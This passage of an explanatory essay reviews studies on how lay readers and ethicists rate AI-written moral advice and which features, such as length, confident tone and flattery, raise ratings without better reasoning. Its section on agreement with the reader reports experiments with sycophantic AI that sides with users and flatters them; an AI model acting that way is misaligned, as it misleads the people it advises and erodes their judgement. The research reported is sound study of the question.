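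Participants answered ten questions about each pair, including which author seemed more intelligent and which response they agreed with more, and could state no preference. Across the ten pairs, the median participant chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author three more times than they chose the students. The median margin was two for rationality and agreement, and one for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and being a better person. The authors did not differ significantly in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed.

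The researchers describe the overall effect as large (r = 0.64), but this statistic mainly reflects how consistently people favoured GPT-4 rather than by how much. Averaged over all ten questions, the median margin was only 1.4 pairs out of ten. A typical participant might have favoured GPT-4 in about five pairs, the student in three or four, and neither in the rest.

The selection process favored the students, because two trained raters had picked the best answers from a class of 68, while the researchers used GPT-4's first answer to each question. But GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324, even after the researchers had set it a length limit. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style, as its title indicates.

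The passages about the robbery show how little reasoning the task required. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 mentioned force and intimidation, the victim's right to safety and autonomy, and the cycle of addiction. GPT-4 sounds more like an ethics textbook, and its passage may well be better. But neither author had to weigh anything, because nothing counted in the robbery's favor. We can't infer from a preference between these passages how either author would handle a real conflict, such as the one between the father and his daughter.

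After the ratings, the researchers asked participants who they thought had written the passages. Only seven suspected a non-human author. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The median participant got seven out of ten right. About 70% said the passages differed in word choice, and the same share said they differed in length.

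The data from Aharoni and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that participants may also have recognised GPT-4 by the higher quality of its answers. Participants favoured GPT-4 more strongly on the moral transgressions than on the breaches of convention, so if quality were the main clue, they should have recognised it more often in the moral cases. They recognised it slightly less often, in about 70% of the moral cases compared with 73% of the conventional ones. With only five pairs of each kind, the difference may come from the particular passages, but it suggests that people can recognise a machine for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers.

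### GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. These adults rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments more often, but the differences were small.

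The researchers then compared GPT-4o with a much stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The 900 evaluators mentioned earlier rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice higher than Appiah's for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, and about the same for nuance. As in the study by Aharoni and colleagues, participants could often identify the AI's texts but had not known while rating them that an AI was involved.

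Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to assume crowd workers' casual judgements are more reliable than Appiah's. Someone who reads quickly, he said, might have legitimate reasons for finding it hard to accept an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. This is a fair objection to the claim that GPT-4o reasons better than Appiah, but it doesn't show the reverse. Readers could have given the same ratings because they recognised better advice or because they missed the point of Appiah's. To find out which, someone would have to assess the arguments without relying on the crowd's opinion or Appiah's reputation.

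GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which The Decoder says could account for part of its advantage. The model may have already seen some of the columns, too. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that its training period overlaps at least partly with the dates of the dilemmas.

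Meincke and colleagues avoided this overlap by choosing 20 Ethicist dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, to make the styles more alike. In a pilot study, lay readers who weren't told who wrote each reply found GPT-4's advice more useful than Appiah's in 59.6% of their choices, while a small panel of ethics experts showed no significant preference. In the main study, lay readers chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when authorship was hidden, and they did not rate either author's advice as significantly more useful. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as Appiah with these readers, or slightly better.

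Some exceptions involve a group in the main study who saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI. For four of the 20 dilemmas, this group chose the AI more often than people who had read both pieces of advice under their authors' names. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these four dilemmas were less emotional than the others. In one, about moving unattended beach gear, Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. Readers may have noticed a visible defect like the one in Text A, although four cases picked out after the fact are weak evidence.

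### Beliefs about the author

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) told the readers in their study from the start that some texts came from an AI. They took 60 short scenarios from earlier research in moral psychology. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people answered each scenario with a yes or no and a justification. Two versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and the later text-davinci-003, also answered each scenario 30 times.

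In early 2024, 230 new participants each read about 45 of these responses, one at a time. For each response they said whether a person or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they agreed with the justification. They earned a small bonus for each author they identified correctly.

Participants identified the author correctly 64% of the time when the AI texts came from davinci-002, and 71% of the time when they came from the later davinci-003. Davinci-003 tended to be pedantic and to repeat the question. When asked whether it was appropriate to leave a man in need by the roadside to protect a car's leather upholstery, it began its answer by repeating nearly the whole question.

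Readers were more likely to suspect an AI when a text was long, had no typos or lacked words like "I". Words such as "additionally" and "reason", which suggest formal argument, also made them suspicious. Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the davinci-002 answers to be shorter and include a few spelling mistakes. Readers' accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance. They still took typos as a sign of a human author, even though the human and rewritten texts now contained about the same number.

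Length, typos and first-person words had almost no effect on whether readers agreed with a text. Readers agreed more with human-written texts on non-moral questions (d = 0.58) and more with AI-written texts on personal dilemmas (d = 0.49), where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Agreement did not differ significantly on impersonal dilemmas.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that readers may have preferred the AI on personal dilemmas because its answers seemed more carefully reasoned. But they measured agreement with the verdict and justification together, and the preference was statistically significant only for davinci-003, which rejected actions such as pushing someone off the bridge more often than the human writers did. Readers who also reject such actions would agree with it more often even if its arguments were no better. The word "murder" in a text predicted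 agreement, while words such as "lives" and "save", which are common in arguments for sacrificing one person to rescue others, predicted disagreement. This suggests that the verdict explains at least part of the preference.

The published paper makes this explanation more plausible than the team's 2024 preprint, *The Moral Turing Test*, did. The preprint described the models as much more utilitarian than people in personal dilemmas, meaning more willing to cause harm for a better overall result. That would mean readers preferred the AI's texts despite their less popular verdicts. The published version instead reports that neither model was more utilitarian than the human participants, and that davinci-003 was less so in personal dilemmas.

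Readers also agreed more with texts they believed a person had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. The difference was significant for all three types of scenario: non-moral questions (d = 0.67), impersonal dilemmas (d = 0.31) and personal dilemmas (d = 0.50). But it nearly disappeared for personal dilemmas among readers of the davinci-003 texts (d = 0.11).

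A reader may reject an argument because she thinks a machine wrote it, or she may decide that a machine wrote it because she finds it unconvincing. Garcia and colleagues also consider whether readers credit people with judgements they like because siding with an AI would be uncomfortable. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because each reader formed her own belief about the author.

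Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned readers to see the authors' names or not. With the names visible, readers chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 46.8% of the time, about seven percentage points less than when the names were hidden. So knowing that an AI wrote the advice does make people like it less, at least when the alternative comes from a human expert. In a group that hadn't seen any advice, 27.4% chose the AI, but this figure isn't directly comparable because they were asked whom they would rather ask, not which advice was more useful.

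The names also affected perceived quality, even though the texts, and therefore the reasoning in them, were the same in both conditions. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points more useful than GPT-4's when they knew who wrote each text and 0.11 points less useful when they didn't, but the second difference was not statistically significant.

### No separate check on the reasoning

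The table shows what each team asked its lay readers. None of the teams had an independent standard for the quality of the reasoning.

| | Preference | Perceived quality | Recognition of the source | Independent check of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | Which response they agreed with more | Which author seemed more intelligent, fair, rational and so on | Which passage a computer wrote | None |
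| Dillion and colleagues | Agreement with the assessments of GPT-3.5 and other people | Moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness, nuance | Whether an AI wrote the text | None |
| Garcia and colleagues | Agreement with the verdict and the justification | Not measured | Whether a person or an AI wrote the text | None |
| Meincke and colleagues | Which advice was more useful | Usefulness from 1 to 7 | Not measured | None |

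Ratings on words like "rational" and "thoughtful" record readers' impressions rather than measure reasoning. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, answers to the ten questions were fairly consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items on a scale go together, was 0.82), possibly because readers formed a general impression of each author and used it to answer most of the questions. They even judged who was the better person from a few sentences about a robbery. But they did distinguish between some qualities, finding GPT-4 more rational but not more compassionate.

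An independent check would require someone to read each text without knowing its author or ratings, and record whether it identifies and weighs the relevant considerations. Researchers could then see whether readers prefer the texts that do. Aharoni and colleagues came closest by having two raters assess the students' answers, but the raters did not assess GPT-4's. The raters also considered how much they agreed with each student, so a well-argued answer could lose marks for its verdict.

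Garcia and colleagues removed some of the texts most useful for such a check. Before the main experiment, they discarded responses without a clear yes or no, including those that argued both sides and never reached a verdict. This made sense for their purposes, because readers can't agree or disagree with a response that gives no verdict. But their readers never saw a text like Text A, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed its most obvious defect.

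The readers in these studies may have recognised good reasoning more often than critics assume, and may have preferred GPT-4 because it argued better than the students. Without a separate assessment of the arguments, the data fit this explanation as well as they fit a preference for polished prose or for conclusions the readers liked.

### Old models and new readers

Two of these papers appeared in 2026, but all the texts come from models that OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024. Garcia and colleagues call their results a snapshot of that generation. They note that later models write substantially better justifications, and say researchers should repeat the tests of recognition, preference and anti-AI bias with newer systems. They think the gap between what readers like and who they believe wrote it is the finding most likely to last, because they attribute it to readers' loyalty to their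 own group rather than to any property of the model.

Newer models could be easier or harder to recognise. Davinci-003's texts were easier to recognise than its predecessor's, so a newer model doesn't necessarily sound more human. But a single prompt made davinci-002's texts much harder to identify, and texts from a model that follows style instructions more closely could presumably be even harder to identify.

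Readers have also changed since the study by Aharoni and colleagues, whose participants said they rarely talked to language models. Most were reluctant to ask one for moral advice. People who use chatbots every day might recognise their writing more easily or mind it less. But participants in the study with more recent experience of language models were no better at spotting GPT-4's passages.

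## Do trained ethicists judge better than other readers?

We might expect ethicists to rate AI advice more discerningly than the public does, but few researchers have checked. Lay readers may like Text A because nobody has taught them to ask how a text uses the values it lists. Someone who marks medical ethics essays has seen many students list values without using them, and ought to spot this flaw quickly.

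### The Wharton experts

The best-known check is a pilot study that Meincke and colleagues ran at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in autumn 2023 for their comparison of GPT-4 with Appiah. Terwiesch and Meincke first reported on the pilot in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023). They recruited 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi) and offered each a $250 gift card; 17 took part. Six experts rated single pieces of advice from 1 to 7. The other 11 read both GPT-4's and Appiah's advice on each dilemma and chose the more useful one, without knowing who had written which.

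The experts chose GPT-4's advice in 61 of 110 cases, or 55.5%. If every choice were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true preferences that fit the data, runs from 46% to 65%.

Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 110 choices as independent when each expert made about ten of them. A pastor who likes GPT-4's tone might choose its advice eight times out of ten, which would reflect her taste more than the views of experts in general. Meincke and colleagues allowed for such habits in the published paper. Their range for the experts' preference for GPT-4, converted from odds, is about 34% to 75%. The experts could have clearly favoured Appiah, clearly favoured GPT-4 or had no preference. Researchers would need nearly 800 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a true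 preference of 55%.

Lay readers in the same pilot chose GPT-4 59.6% of the time, which was statistically significant. The two groups differ by only four percentage points, and the lay figure is well inside the experts' range, so the difference is weak evidence that experts are harder to impress. Wharton business students chose GPT-4 least often, at 51.3%.

The six experts who rated single texts gave Appiah an average of 4.94 and GPT-4 an average of 4.92, but they produced only 60 ratings. Even if those ratings were independent and split equally between Appiah and GPT-4, the true difference could be about 0.7 points in either direction. Meincke and colleagues nevertheless write that the pilot "established" that experts find advice from the two equally valuable. Their analysis of all three groups together does rule out a large advantage for Appiah, but only 60 of its roughly 810 ratings came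 from the experts.

*Scientific Reports* published the study in March 2026, and the university publicised it in July, but the expert data are from 2023. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026), even seasoned professionals were unable to say which author's advice was more useful. The experts were stating a preference, and the researchers had no correct answers to mark them against, though the article makes the study sound like a test the experts failed.

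### Usefulness and reasoning

The researchers asked the experts which advice was more useful to the person with the dilemma. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that they did not define "useful", and that some raters may have been thinking of practical advice and others of compassion. In the published paper, Meincke and colleagues add that participants judged the substance and the writing together.

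One of the dilemmas shows what a judgement of usefulness can leave out. A man who lives on a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month has told his spouse, a hard-working doctor, that he is a consultant, and he wonders whether to confess. GPT-4 encourages him to be open because his spouse has been making decisions about their shared life without knowing the facts, which is a good reason.

But GPT-4 also suggests that the doctor might have worked less hard if they had known about this safety net, ignoring the man's statement that he has repeatedly told his spouse they don't need to work. It also doesn't mention the consulting job he invented, which means he has lied as well as kept a secret. An ethicist could notice both defects and still find the advice useful, because the man probably should tell his spouse, so her choice between GPT-4 and Appiah wouldn't show what she had noticed.

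The panel also mixed several kinds of expertise. Terwiesch and Meincke found most of its members through their personal networks and call the selection "somewhat arbitrary". A pastor may have spent decades advising people in trouble without ever studying how to analyze an argument. *MoReBench* (2025) used stricter criteria to recruit its rubric writers, looking for a doctorate related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience.

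The test also wasn't perfectly blind, because some experts and students wrote to the researchers that they suspected an AI had written some of the advice. But almost all the experts said they found it hard to guess which pieces, so their suspicions probably did little to favour either author.

### Other expert panels

In *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics* (Balas, Wadden and colleagues, 2024), six ethicists assessed GPT-4's answers to eight difficult medical cases. The average score was 4.1 out of 5. GPT-4 did best on technical clarity (4.7) and worst on depth and acceptability (both 3.8).

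The ethicists were less favourable in their comments than in their scores. They said that GPT-4 could identify the key issues but struggled with the nuances of the dilemmas and misapplied some moral principles. Misapplying a principle is a serious flaw in an ethical argument, and the lay studies did not measure it separately. The comments are some evidence that ethicists notice such flaws, but Balas and colleagues did not give the same answers to lay readers, who might also have noticed the flaws.

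The ethicists agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.71). This statistic estimates the share of variation in scores due to differences between the answers rather than to differences between raters or random error. It would be 1 if the raters agreed perfectly. *From Bytes to Bedside* (BMJ, 2023) acknowledges that it used few dilemmas and a select group of ethicists.

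*Large language models in medical ethics* (2024), a commentary on the study, is subtitled "useful but not expert". That may well be true of GPT-4, but the scores alone can't establish it, because the panel assessed only the model's answers. A hospital ethicist writing about the same eight cases might also have scored 3.8 for depth.

Some panels are even smaller. In *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios* (2025), one clinician and one ethicist scored GPT-4's advice for relevance, succinctness, practicability and clarity. None of these criteria measures whether the advice weighs one consideration against another. With only one ethicist, the study also can't separate the effect of ethics training from personal taste.

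Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, ran a three-year blind comparison of human and AI answers. They recruited 16 Chinese-speaking philosophers and philosophy students as raters. Four were professors, three were undergraduates and only two specialised in ethics. Each year, the raters proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from a machine's. Eleven professors of philosophy answered one question each, and a current OpenAI model answered all of them. The raters scored the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria they had designed.

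| Year | Model | Average score, AI | Average score, professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model led on every criterion, including argumentative rigour (4.4 against 3.9), philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). Yet in interviews the raters still said that AI lacked depth and originality. They may have been prejudiced against AI, and scored it fairly only when they didn't know which answers it had written. Or they may have given higher scores to polished writing, and expressed their considered view in the interviews.

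A third explanation is that the high ratings and the complaints in the interviews were about different things, so both could be accurate. One participant said that when he tried to show that a model's argument about free will led to an absurd conclusion, the model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. He learned this by raising an objection, which a rater with one finished answer can't do.

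There are also reasons to doubt that the model really outperformed the professors. Meng and colleagues paid each participant only 40 yuan a year, so the professors had little incentive to write their best. Each professor also answered only one question, so the human average is based on 11 answers a year. According to the paper, the statistical analysis is still in progress.

There is very little direct evidence on this question. The Wharton pilot and the study by Meng and colleagues both compare human and AI texts blind, but together they had only 33 trained raters. Only the Wharton pilot was specifically about moral advice, and just 11 people in it compared the human and the AI directly. All the models are old by current standards; the newest is GPT-4.5.

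A committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge essays in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which accepts entries until 31 October 2026. The essays must be mainly AI-generated, so the judges will know roughly how they were written and will have no human essays to compare them with. The results may show how good the best AI philosophy is, but not whether experts can tell it from human work.

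### What does ethical training improve?

Research on philosophers offers more evidence, though it concerns their judgements about moral cases, not AI texts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. For example, someone might decide whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, and then whether to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. The order should not matter, but people who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly.

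Philosophers were as susceptible to this order effect as everyone else. The order even influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested possible remedies in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). This time they also varied the wording, using a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 over a gamble on saving everyone. When the same programme is described as one in which 400 will die, most prefer the gamble. Philosophers again did no better than other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't help. Philosophers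 who claimed expertise on the issues in the test were no less affected.

In a later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases, but had a slight advantage over the laypeople in some cases. So training may help a little, but it doesn't stop irrelevant factors from influencing moral judgement.

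Defenders of philosophical expertise can reply that these experiments test the wrong skill. An ethicist's first reaction to a trolley problem may be no better than anyone else's, but she can still be better at judging arguments. Peter Singer expected this in *Moral Experts* (1972) because philosophers have practice in detecting invalid inferences, understand moral concepts, and have time to think about moral problems. A 2010 study by Jonathan Livengood and colleagues offers some indirect support for the claim about reasoning. People with philosophical training did better on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer than similarly educated people without it.

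A rater needs both abilities. An ethicist can see that Text A's recommendation doesn't follow from its three values just by checking the argument. But if a text says that the father's question outweighs his daughter's fear of distressing him, the ethicist needs a view about how much each consideration matters to decide whether that is reasonable. The order and framing experiments suggest that such views can shift for bad reasons. She might give more weight to the daughter's fear, for example, if she has just read a case in which bad news drove a patient to despair.

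Meincke and colleagues used random ordering, which stops order effects from consistently favouring one author but doesn't make individual judgements more reliable. Ethicists' skill in argument may also make them unusually good at finding objections to the reasoning behind verdicts they dislike.

### Recognising Daniel Dennett

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, reports an early experiment that directly compared specialists with other readers. The researchers further trained GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

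| Readers | Number | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | 24% |
| Guessing at random | | 20% |

The experts chose a machine's answer about half the time, though the researchers had expected them to get 80% right. They did barely better than the blog readers. A background in philosophy seems to have helped a lot, since the blog readers were right twice as often as the ordinary participants, but specialist knowledge of Dennett added little. However, the blog readers chose to take part and may have been unusually keen or well informed.

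The experiment tested whether experts could recognise Dennett's own answers. An expert could pick the right one because she remembered one of his favourite examples, even if she thought a machine's argument was better. An expert who chose a machine's answer may also have been right that it was good Dennettian philosophy, since the model had been trained on his books and could produce his kind of argument without having reasoned its way to his views. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 was much weaker than later models, but the experiment is still a good reason not to assume that specialists will detect an imitation in their own field.

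Outside experiments, experts rarely have to judge a text without knowing its source. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), an essay on Daily Nous, argues that the source is legitimate evidence of quality. A reader has more reason to take an article seriously if a respected colleague chose its words carefully than if the colleague only approved an AI's draft. On this view, blind ratings remove evidence that experts normally use, and may make experts look less discerning than they are in practice. But if raters knew who or what wrote each text, a study could not separate their use of this evidence from prejudice against machines.

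### Disagreement without carelessness

When experts give the same ethical text different scores, some of them may have read it badly, but they may also hold different moral theories. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, and a Kantian, who holds that people have duties to each other whatever the results, can read the nurse's case with equal care and give different weight to the father's claim to the truth.

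Suppose two such ethicists rate 100 justifications. Half weigh the considerations against each other and half only list them, and both ethicists always see the difference. If they are asked whether each text weighs the considerations, they agree every time and Cohen's kappa is 1.

Now suppose the ethicists are asked whether each text contains good moral reasoning. Both reject the 50 lists. Of the other 50 texts, 20 use weights that both accept, 15 use weights that only the consequentialist accepts, and 15 use weights that only the Kantian accepts. Each ethicist approves 35 texts and rejects 65, and they agree on 70. They would agree on 54.5% by chance (0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.545), so kappa is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.34. Agreement has fallen from perfect to poor, although neither ethicist has misread any of the texts.

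Shafiei and colleagues found a similar contrast when three people annotated 100 moral dilemmas. The annotators' kappa was 0.92 when they judged what would benefit the person in the dilemma, but only about 0.32 to 0.36 when they judged which decision was preferable, even though they could read what the consequences would be. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they agreed so closely on the first question. A panel of ethicists might agree more about the decisions, or less if its members were committed to rival theories.

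Doctors disagree about such questions too. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), 12 physicians each answered about 125 medical ethics questions. They agreed with each other 55.9% of the time and with three language models 57.9% of the time, while the models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time. The paper takes this consistency as a sign that models could be useful consultants in ambiguous cases. But models that learned from similar texts may agree because they share assumptions, which would not make their answers better.

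Researchers can partly separate carelessness from principled disagreement by giving raters the same texts again a few weeks later. A committed Kantian should give much the same scores as before, while a careless rater will often contradict herself. Carelessness, principled disagreement or vague criteria could explain why the six ethicists in the study by Balas and colleagues agreed only moderately. A rater asked to score "acceptability", for instance, may apply her own moral theory.

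Averaging the scores hides such disagreements and can favour the less committed text. Suppose half of a panel gives Text B a 7 for usefulness and the other half, who side with the daughter, give it a 2, for an average of 4.5. If everyone finds Text A harmless and gives it a 5, Text A wins, although nobody thought it excellent and half the panel thought Text B could hardly be better. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that their own averages penalise controversial advice in this way. Terwiesch told Penn Today that Appiah's explanation of their results was that GPT-4 is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". If Appiah is right, raters would rarely take many points off its advice, whatever theory they held.

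## What raises a rating without improving the reasoning?

If GPT-4's advice is as persuasive as Appiah believes, some of its good ratings may come from the way it writes. A skilled writer could make even Text A sound much better without repairing its reasoning:

> You are facing one of the hardest moments in nursing, and it does you credit that you stopped to ask. Respect for autonomy, a cornerstone of biomedical ethics, supports your patient's claim to information about his own prognosis. Beneficence and non-maleficence remind us that he is frightened and that the wrong words can wound. Veracity, in turn, sustains the trust on which every clinical relationship depends. His daughter's concern, too, deserves a compassionate hearing. No single principle can settle the matter. The ethically sound course is therefore a carefully calibrated balance, one that honours his dignity, her love and your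 own professional integrity.

This version is longer and smoother than Text A. It uses the vocabulary of medical ethics, sounds confident, considers the daughter and compliments the nurse, but it still doesn't settle whether she should answer the patient's question. "Beneficence" and "non-maleficence", the duties to do good and to avoid harm, rename the kindness in Text A, and "veracity" renames its honesty. The word "therefore" only makes the conclusion look as if it follows from these principles.

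Researchers have measured how several of these changes affect ratings. Most of their experiments used other kinds of text, and the raters were lay readers or experts in other fields, so the results apply to ethicists only by analogy.

### Length

A long text looks like it took effort, and it gives each reader more chances to find a point she likes. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, 322 people rated explanations of different lengths, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. Participants found the longer explanations more satisfying, whether or not they mentioned the brain.

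*PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human raters with LLM judges on pairs of model-written answers in several languages. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, the LLM judges preferred it about 60% of the time, and people did so slightly more often. The preference was weaker when the difference in length was larger. Some of the longer answers may have been better, so we can't attribute the whole preference to length.

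The same doubt applies to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examined LLM judges' scores for medical answers. Among answers to the same question, those twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on the rubric. A cleaner test would reword an answer at greater length without adding information, although *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that rewording may also change its fluency and style. Length could also explain part of GPT-4's advantage over the students in Aharoni and colleagues' study.

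### Ease of reading

When a text is easy to read, readers may take that as a sign that its argument is sound. Jan Feld, Corinna Lines and Libby Ross tested this by asking 30 economists to judge papers by PhD students in economics. Each economist read five papers in their original form and five different papers that had been edited for language.

The economists rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher overall and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference, according to an excerpt from the study in Marginal Revolution's *Writing Matters* (2022). Better writing raised these experts' opinion of work in their own discipline, and it may well do the same for ethicists.

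*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with a language model's attempts to improve them. Human raters tended to prefer the model's versions, mainly for clarity and excitement. They also slightly preferred them for authenticity, which the model had not been told to improve.

Simple readability formulas don't predict ratings well. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), none of the formulas had a correlation above about 0.3 with human essay scores. But these formulas mostly measure things like word and sentence length, so a rambling essay in short sentences would score as readable even if its main point were hard to find.

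### Confident and hedged tone

Confidence can make a writer seem knowledgeable. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a text seemed. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which caused the other, because good texts may also seem more assertive.

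In a moral text, a hedge can be part of the reasoning. Text B recommends telling the father "unless he has shown that he would rather not know". Removing this condition would make the advice sound firmer, but the nurse would no longer know when to depart from it. A rater who rewards confidence could therefore prefer the worse argument. However, a writer who adds "perhaps" to every sentence doesn't tell the nurse when to depart from the advice.

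### Technical moral vocabulary

Technical terms make the writer seem like an expert. In another experiment in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, 255 people compared good explanations with bad ones. They generally chose the good explanation, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In a further experiment, any reference to the brain had the same effect, even without jargon.

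Later studies found a weaker effect or none. Psych Safety's *Replicating the 'Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations' Effect* describes a 2024 replication by Väth and colleagues with 430 people of varying expertise. The effect was much weaker than in the original 2008 study, and people at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones. Lonergan and Nagel (2025), in *Three Preregistered Tests of the Reductive Allure Effect*, studied a related effect in which, for example, irrelevant chemistry terms improve ratings of a biology explanation. None of their three experiments reproduced it.

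So the terms in the polished Text A may impress people less than we might expect. Formal wording could even count against it, since it made readers in the study by Garcia and colleagues suspect that an AI had written the text. The terms may have more effect on LLM judges. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that these judges tend to favour complex terminology, numbers and citations of authorities, even when the details are wrong.

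### Agreement with the reader

People like to hear that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with moral advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They asked 804 people to imagine being the narrator in a personal conflict where users of an online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the forum. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either supported them or did not.

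In 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments in *Science*, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants rated the quality of the supportive replies about 9% higher and trusted the supportive AI more. All the participants were lay people.

People can like an agreeable adviser without believing its advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say their chosen AI gave the most useful advice.

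Ethicists on a panel are usually judging advice to someone else, so flattery should affect them less. They may still favour a text that reaches their own verdict, which is partly reasonable. An ethicist who is confident that the father should hear the truth has some reason to suspect a mistake in any argument for silence, but she should find the mistake before she lowers the score.

### Even-handed framing

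An even-handed text can seem fair and well informed. It also gives readers on both sides little to object to, as Text A's call for balance does.

The experiments on flattery provide indirect and mixed evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, yet participants rated these replies higher. In the study with three AIs, people who chose the challenging one were more likely than those who chose the flattering one to say it gave the most objective advice. Lay readers may therefore recognise balance and still prefer support when the conflict is their own.

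Neither experiment varied even-handedness alone. The supportive replies in Cheng and colleagues' study also reached a different verdict, which could explain the higher ratings. To isolate the effect, researchers could add a sympathetic sentence about the daughter to Text A, change nothing else, and ask readers with no stake in the case to rate both versions.

### The halo effect

These features can also raise scores for unrelated qualities through the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by Edward Thorndike in 1920. A rater's general impression of a text influences the score she gives each quality. If she finds the polished Text A pleasant to read, for example, she may also score its reasoning highly.

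Hosking and colleagues found signs that one fault in an answer can lower its ratings on other qualities. They showed crowdworkers answers to the wrong question, which deserved low marks for relevance but were no more likely than other answers to contradict themselves or contain false statements. The crowdworkers also marked them down for self-contradiction and factual errors.

A warning sign is that scores for different qualities correlate almost perfectly. This isn't proof of a halo, because good writers often write clearly and also reason well. Researchers can check by writing texts in which the two qualities vary independently. Suppose raters score four such texts from 1 to 7:

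| Text | Score for clarity | Score for weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, weighs the considerations | 6 | 6 |
| Clear, only lists them | 6 | 5 |
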